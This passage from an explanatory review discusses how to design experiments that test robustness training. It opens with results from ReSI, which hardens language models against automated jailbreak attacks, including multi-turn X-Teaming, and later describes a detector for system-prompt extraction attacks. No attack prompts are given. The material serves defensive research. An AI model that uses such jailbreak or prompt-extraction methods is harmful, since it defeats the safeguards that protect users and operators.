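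The strongest results on unfamiliar attacks come from *ReSI* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). In each round, three automated methods attack a model, and an AI research agent tries ways of training it on the successful attacks. The best updated model becomes the next target only if it reduces attack success and largely preserves instruction-following and compliance with harmless requests. The table shows results before the first round and after the last accepted one. Training did not use X-Teaming, which spreads an attack over several turns of conversation.

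| Model | Accepted rounds | WildJailbreak success | X-Teaming success | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 2 | 11.1 → 0.5 | 80.5 → 17.0 | 96.0 → 98.8 |
| Ministral-3-14B | 2 | 85.2 → 2.6 | 100 → 27.7 | 96.0 → 93.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 3 | 35.2 → 0.7 | 98.7 → 37.7 | 96.4 → 98.4 |
| Safin-1 | 1 | 2.1 → 0.4 | 64.8 → 43.4 | 88.4 → 85.6 |

X-Teaming's success rate fell by 21 to 72 points, while the share of harmless requests answered rose for two models and fell by only 2.8 points for the others, so extra refusals cannot explain most of the gain. Ministral also lost 5 points on difficult science questions. The comparison models were the originals and versions trained with other safety methods, so it is unknown how much of the gain ordinary safety training without attacks would have produced. One of those methods, MAGIC, which trains an attacker and a defender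 against each other by a fixed procedure, exactly matched the result on Qwen.

Scores from before and after the whole process also cannot show whether each round made the next one easier. Safin gained the least and had only one accepted round, but it also started with the lowest X-Teaming success rate. DeepSeek had the most rounds but gained less than Ministral.

For every model, the loop ended because no further update passed the checks. This looks more like diminishing returns than growing strength, but the checks may have ended the loop too early. Zheng and colleagues measured progress between rounds on requests from WildJailbreak, and by the end attacks from that collection succeeded less than 3 percent of the time. X-Teaming attacks still succeeded 17 to 43 percent of the time, so the models still had many weaknesses that the WildJailbreak test could barely detect.

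## How to design an experiment that separates benefit from survival

Most of the studies described so far lack at least one comparison that would separate benefit from survival. Zheng and colleagues, for example, had no comparison models that received equal safety training without attacks. A single design can include all these comparisons.

### What to measure

Suppose an experimenter has $K$ perturbation families, such as blurs, noises and colour changes. For each family $k$, the experimenter trains a model $\theta_{-k}$ on all the other families and tests it on family $k$. The matched baseline $\theta_0$ takes the same test. If $S_k$ is a model's score on family $k$, the average transfer gain is

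$$G = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big[S_k(\theta_{-k}) - S_k(\theta_0)\big]$$

Each family of corruptions counts equally in the average. If the experimenter averaged over individual corruptions instead, a benchmark with ten kinds of blur and two kinds of noise would mostly measure resistance to blur.

The change in clean accuracy belongs beside it:

$$\Delta C = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big[S_{\text{clean}}(\theta_{-k}) - S_{\text{clean}}(\theta_0)\big]$$

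Without the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs, a reader could not tell whether a higher score under perturbation meant that the model had become better at its task overall or that it had improved at the expense of ordinary inputs. Effective robustness can check for the first possibility.

### A baseline with the same chances

If the baseline gets less data, training or tuning, an experimenter may credit the perturbations with a gain that ordinary training would also have produced with the same resources. This happened in domain generalization, where models train on data from several sources, such as photographs and paintings, and are tested on another source. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared eight specialized methods with plain training on seven datasets. It tried 20 random settings for each method and repeated the whole study, including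 the search for settings, three times. Carefully tuned plain training matched the state of the art on every dataset.

On four datasets it also beat the best published results, by 0.8 to 2.0 points. That comparison is less fair, because most earlier work on two of those datasets had used a smaller network. Later, *ERM++* (2023) improved plain training by more than 5 percent on a standard set of five datasets, mainly by changing the training length, the network's initialization and the validation split. A new method that beat the older baseline by 5 percent might therefore have no advantage over a better-tuned baseline.

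Tuning each training method equally well can require different settings, because a learning rate that suits clean data may be too high for noisy data. *Prompt-Robust Language Models* (2026) searches for a separate learning rate for each combination of model and training method.

Matching the baseline's computation is difficult because an update against a ten-step attack takes about 11 times as much computation as an ordinary update, since each step of the attack needs its own gradient. An experimenter can give the baseline the same number of updates, to test whether perturbed updates improve the model more than ordinary ones, or the same total computation, to test whether the attacks were worth the extra computation. The best design includes both baselines and stops each one early if its validation score starts to fall.

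The experimenter also has to decide which perturbations the baseline keeps. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz still cropped, flipped and recoloured most of the photographs in their plain training. Comparing against a baseline like this measures what further perturbations add to the usual ones. Measuring the effect of all perturbation requires a baseline without crops, flips or recolouring.

### Holding out whole families

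The whole family of related perturbations has to be kept out of both training and tuning. If an experiment leaves out only the exact test perturbation, protection against a similar one can look like transfer, as it did for the networks that trained on overlaid shifted images and then coped with motion blur. An experimenter who trains 20 versions and keeps the one that does best on the test family has used that family for tuning.

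*Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) follows this rule with a detector for prompts that try to extract a language model's hidden instructions. The paper leaves each of four attack families in turn out of both training and validation. The detector caught at least 99.9 percent of the attacks in every left-out family and flagged no harmless prompts. The detector may transfer broadly, or the four families may be much alike, and the protocol alone can't show which.

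Tuning should use different perturbation families from the final test. Mintun and colleagues liken augmentations to a training set and corruptions to a test set, and point out that both sets are tiny. They recommend separate validation and test corruptions that do not resemble each other, whereas ImageNet-C's four extra corruptions resemble its main ones.

With six families, the experimenter can leave out two at a time, using one for tuning and the other for testing. There are 15 such pairs, so trying 20 settings takes 300 training runs. Each run can be used twice, because the two families can swap roles. The experimenter then does six final runs with the chosen settings, each on five families. Repeating everything three times brings the total to 918 runs. The baseline needs only 20 runs per repetition because its training data do not change, but it should be tuned on the same families.

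Leaving out each corruption family in turn keeps one lucky choice from deciding the result. When Mintun and colleagues dropped blue noise and the checkerboard from ImageNet-$\bar{C}$, AutoAugment's gain shrank from 2.0 points to 0.1 and Patch Gaussian's from 1.1 to 0.2.

Someone still has to decide where one family ends and the next begins. Laugros and colleagues grouped their corruptions with an overlap score. Let $R_c^m$ be the accuracy of model $m$ under corruption $c$ divided by its clean accuracy. Model $m_1$ trained on corruption $c_1$, model $m_2$ trained on $c_2$, and model $s$ trained on clean images. The score is

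$$O = \max\left\{0,\; \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{R_{c_2}^{m_1}-R_{c_2}^{s}}{R_{c_2}^{m_2}-R_{c_2}^{s}} + \frac{R_{c_1}^{m_2}-R_{c_1}^{s}}{R_{c_1}^{m_1}-R_{c_1}^{s}}\right)\right\}$$

Each fraction compares the benefit of training on the other corruption with the benefit of direct training. Suppose the clean model keeps 50 percent of its accuracy under either corruption, and each trained model keeps 90 percent under the corruption it was trained on. If $m_1$ keeps 70 percent under $c_2$ and $m_2$ keeps 60 percent under $c_1$, the fractions are 0.5 and 0.25, and the overlap is 0.375.

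The resulting groups also held for 21 other models, where robustness to two corruptions had an average correlation of 0.67 if they came from the same group and 0.10 if they came from different ones. However, using these groups as the families in a transfer experiment would be partly circular. The method separates corruptions when training on one gives little protection against the other, so a test across groups would be biased towards the narrow view. The experimenter should define families by the process that produces the corruptions, and use the overlap score only to find corruptions that are closely related despite being produced by different processes.

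### Scores, drops and strengths

The experimenter should report scores as well as drops, because a weaker model can have the smaller drop, as the invented model S did. Laugros and colleagues compare drops only between models with similar clean accuracy, but reporting both measures makes that restriction unnecessary.

Testing at only one attack strength can miss a collapse in accuracy at a slightly higher strength. In Ibrahim, Guille-Escuret and colleagues (2022), *Towards Out-of-Distribution Adversarial Robustness*, a small network trained on clean digits and three kinds of attack scored 92.9 percent against one of them, DeepFool, but 7.1 percent against a stronger version of it. Another network, which also had a penalty for doing much better against some attacks than others, scored 84.6 and 64.8 percent. A researcher who tested only at the training strength would have chosen the first network,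 though it did far worse against the stronger attack.

Extreme perturbation strengths make it hard to compare models. Ibrahim and colleagues made one attack so strong that every network scored about 5 percent or less, which left almost no room for a difference. Useful strengths range from zero, where the test measures clean accuracy, to a level at which the baseline fails often but not always.

The strength of the perturbation during training matters too. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026) made tools fail at random during training and then tested the agents with working tools. Low failure rates changed the success rate only slightly, while a rate of 10 percent clearly lowered it. An experimenter who tried only one rate could have concluded that such noise is harmless or that it is harmful, depending on the rate. Because the tools never failed in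 the test, the experiment measures how training with failures affected performance with working tools, but not whether it helped the agents handle failures.

### Difficulty and the choice of test

Extra difficulty alone may explain part of a gain from training with noise, so the experiment needs a third group of models that train on harder tasks without noise. If noise lowers a model's success rate from 80 to 60 percent, its counterpart in the third group should get tasks on which it succeeds about 60 percent of the time. The experimenter has to repeat this matching during training, because models may get used to noise faster than to hard problems.

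Suppose agents trained on harder clean tasks beat the ordinary baseline by 3 points on held-out families, and agents trained on perturbed tasks beat it by 4. Then only 1 of the 4 points is specific to perturbation. This control can fail if the harder tasks contain natural disturbances. For instance, photographs that classifiers often get wrong may be dark or blurred.

The stopping point also affects the comparison. Chen and colleagues report that moderate noise may slightly lower an agent's performance when first introduced, although their noise-trained agent later moved ahead. A team that stopped early could find a loss, and a team that kept training until it saw a gain could always report one. The team should fix the length of training, or a rule for ending it, in advance.

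Developers who know the final test can unintentionally tune their method to it, even if they never train on it. At least one stress test should therefore be chosen after the weights are fixed. Someone outside the team can pick it at random from a large pool of perturbations. Random selection matters because anyone free to try many tests will eventually find one that gives the result they want, whether they are a critic looking for a failure or a developer looking for a pass.

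### Checking that a test is new

A perturbation with a new name can still resemble something in the training data. Three checks help detect this, but each can miss some cases.

Feature distances, such as those that Li and colleagues calculated for LAION-C, can miss a similarity that the network does not represent. Mintun and colleagues suspect that theirs missed the similarity between blue noise and impulse noise because one adds dark pixels and the other bright ones. The distance between AutoAugment and fog also failed to predict AutoAugment's error on fog. Repeating the calculation with a second type of network, as they did, reduces the risk of errors specific to one design, but both networks may still miss the same similarity.

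Searching the training data can find examples of the test perturbation. A search by name misses images whose captions don't mention it, such as a foggy street captioned only as a street, just as filters for matching text missed reworded questions. The search also has to cover everything the model has trained on, including its pretraining data, where a perturbation absent from its final training may have been common. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) measures robustness to 23 types of perturbation, including snow, blur and JPEG compression, and studies the role of pretraining.

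Researchers may also need to search the test set for images of the wrong kind. Mayilvahanan and colleagues cleaned theirs so that a test of drawings contained only drawings. Without that step, a few photographs among the drawings could raise the score of a model that had learned nothing about drawings.

The remaining check is to train a classifier to tell perturbations apart. Ibrahim and colleagues trained a vision transformer on images altered by various attacks to identify the source of each alteration from nine options. It was right 45.1 percent of the time, compared with 11 percent by chance, so the attacks leave somewhat different traces.

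The classifier made two kinds of error that the average doesn't show. It often failed to recognize one attack because many of that attack's attempts had stopped early and left the image almost unchanged. It also mistook the stronger version of DeepFool for another attack with the same limit on pixel changes, but a second classifier that had to separate only those two could tell them apart. So when a classifier can't distinguish two perturbations, the reason may be that the classifier is weak.

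A test perturbation may be closely related to those used in training even if a classifier can tell them apart. A classifier can easily separate mild blur from strong blur, or a known attack from a version with one setting changed, though each pair belongs to a single family. If a good classifier cannot distinguish the test perturbation from those in training, the test is probably not new.

### Why more test images would not settle the matter

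Suppose an experiment with six held-out families finds transfer gains of 6, 4, 1, 0, −1 and −4 points. The mean is 1.0. The squared distances from the mean add up to 64, so the standard deviation is $\sqrt{64/5}\approx 3.58$ and the standard error of the mean is $3.58/\sqrt{6}\approx 1.46$. With only six values, a 95 percent interval extends 2.57 standard errors on each side of the mean, from about −2.8 to 4.8. The average gain over similar families could be large, zero or negative.

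Now suppose each family has 10,000 test images, and the trained model and the baseline differ in correctness on 20 percent of them. An experimenter who treated all 60,000 images as independent would get a standard error of only 0.18 and an interval from 0.6 to 1.4. That interval is valid for the average over these six families, but not for families outside the test, which are the ones that matter for a claim of general benefit.

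*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) describes the same mistake in tests of language models. One reading test has 9,622 questions but only 588 passages, and questions about the same passage tend to be easy or hard together. Allowing for this raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34. Miller also recommends comparing two models question by question, because they tend to get the same questions wrong, so much of the variation cancels. The six gains are already paired differences of this kind.

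If $\sigma_F^2$ is the variance of the true gains between families, $\sigma_I^2$ is the variance of the paired difference between images, and each of $K$ families has $n$ images, then

$$\mathrm{Var}(G) = \frac{\sigma_F^2}{K} + \frac{\sigma_I^2}{Kn}$$

Adding images to each family shrinks only the second term. In the example, $\sigma_I^2/n$ is 0.2 and $\sigma_F^2$ is about 12.6, so the second term is already negligible. The table shows what other designs would achieve if the mean gain stayed at 1.0 and the families varied as much as before.

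| Families | Images per family | Total images | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 10,000 | 60,000 | 1.46 | −2.8 to 4.8 |
| 6 | 1,000,000 | 6,000,000 | 1.45 | −2.7 to 4.7 |
| 24 | 2,500 | 60,000 | 0.75 | −0.5 to 2.5 |
| 60 | 1,000 | 60,000 | 0.49 | 0.0 to 2.0 |

Using a hundred times as many images would barely narrow the interval, but spreading the original number over 60 families would make it just exclude zero. Few researchers could assemble 60 distinct families, so such experiments can reliably detect only large or consistent gains. For example, a mean gain of 4 points with the same spread would be significant with six families.

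Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, found a similar limit in real data from about 30,000 agent runs. They scored benchmarks from 0 to 1 on how reliably they rank language models, where 1 means the ranking would not depend on the particular tasks or on the software that connects the model to its tools. Adding unlimited tasks of the same kind would raise a benchmark's reliability by at most 0.097, because each benchmark had used only two or three versions of that software. According to their statistical model, spreading a fixed number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one would raise reliability from about 0.44 to 0.75.

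Even the wide interval in the six-family example may be too narrow. Its calculation assumes that the families are a random sample, but researchers usually choose perturbations that are easy to program. The six trained models are also not independent, since any two of them share four of their five training families. Every gain is also measured against the same baseline. If an unlucky training run lowers the baseline's score by 2 points on every family, all six gains rise by 2 points, but the spread between them and the standard error stay the same. Retraining the baseline several times would reveal the problem.

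A user may care more about the next disturbance than about the average. For a single new family of disturbances, the same figures give a range of about −8.9 to 10.9 points, so perturbation training could help on average and still do serious harm under the particular disturbance a system encounters.

### A trial of repeated exposure

The comparison between a disturbed robot and its undisturbed twin can be expanded into a full trial. *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity* (Schulz, 2026) is a good template, although it is about rewards, not perturbations.

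Schulz borrowed a design from animal research in which two animals receive the same shocks but only one can stop them. Two identical copies of a small language model played a simple game for 64 updates. One copy's rewards depended on its answers, and the other received the same rewards whatever it answered. Schulz then cleared the prompt and reset the optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the weights, so that only the weights retained any effect of the game. Both copies then learned a new task, and Schulz measured how much each improved from its own starting score.

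The copies with control over their rewards improved more than the copies without it in all eight pairs, by 4.0 points on average. A third group, given only the training that all the groups shared, learned about as fast as the copies without control. The difference within pairs therefore came more from the benefit of having control than from the harm of lacking it. Without this reference group, there would be no way to tell whether the difference came entirely from harm to the copies without control.

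A trial of disturbances could follow the same plan:

1. Take several independently trained starting models and make identical copies of each.
2. Expose one copy to a series of disturbances from different families, and let it learn from each.
3. Give its twin the same number of updates on undisturbed tasks, and another copy the same number on harder undisturbed tasks. Keep a reference copy with no further training.
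4. After 0, 3, 6 and 9 disturbances, duplicate every system and test the duplicates, so that the test does not become part of the exposure.
5. Give all the duplicates the same new disturbance, from a family that none of them has met, and the same amount of data to learn from.
6. Record the score before the first update and at fixed points afterward.

The table gives invented results, as the number of updates each system needs to recover from the new disturbance.

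| Earlier disturbances | Exposed system | Unexposed twin | Updates saved by exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| 3 | 700 | 750 | 50 |
| 6 | 500 | 600 | 100 |
| 9 | 400 | 550 | 150 |

After nine disturbances, the exposed system needs 600 fewer updates than at the start. Its twin needs 450 fewer without any disturbances, so exposure accounts for only a quarter of the improvement. The last column is evidence for antifragility because it grows with the number of earlier disturbances. If it stayed at 50, only the first exposure would have helped.

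The starting score and the speed of learning should be reported separately, because a system that starts lower can improve faster. On two of the four goals in Schulz's new task, the copies with control started 2.4 and 0.9 points behind their twins, but after four updates they were 9.7 and 12.2 points ahead. A system can also improve less yet score higher throughout, as when one goes from 80 to 90 percent while another goes from 50 to 85. *Rethinking Transfer in Continual Learning* (2026) lists room for improvement among the conditions for past experience to help with a new task, so the new disturbance has to be hard enough for every system to gain from practice.

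Another possible comparison is a system that starts the new task with random weights. *NeuMoSync* (2026) uses one to separate a design's basic learning speed from the benefit of earlier knowledge. This comparison can show how hard the new disturbance is to learn from scratch. It cannot replace the unexposed twin, because starting from random weights removes all the effects of earlier training, including any change in learning speed like the one Schulz found.

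The trial also needs a long series of task changes. Seth, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Task diversity produces systematic transfer but inhibits continual reinforcement learning*, trained agents on ten successive sets of tasks in a grid world, where they combined objects to make a target object. When each set contained 65,536 combinations of map and recipe structure, the agents began each new set at almost the success rate they had reached on the previous one. Agents with less variety lost more at each change, so a test with a single change would have favoured the greatest variety. But by the end of the tenth set, the agents with 65,536 combinations succeeded 81 percent of the time, compared with 94 percent for those with only 256. The experiment did not include agents whose tasks never changed, so it compares amounts of variety but cannot show how training on changing tasks compares with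 training on fixed ones.

A series that ends in one new disturbance provides only a single case, so each family of disturbances should take a turn as the final test, with the others before it in random order. Each set of copies from one starting model counts as one observation, no matter how many tasks the copies attempt.

The experimenter should also count the failures caused by the exposure itself. Suppose the nine disturbances caused 3,000 more failed tasks than undisturbed practice, and each later disturbance causes 150 fewer failures as a result. The system then has to go through 20 more disturbances before it has avoided as many failures as the exposure added. This doesn't apply if the developers can create the first nine disturbances in a simulator, where failures do no harm.
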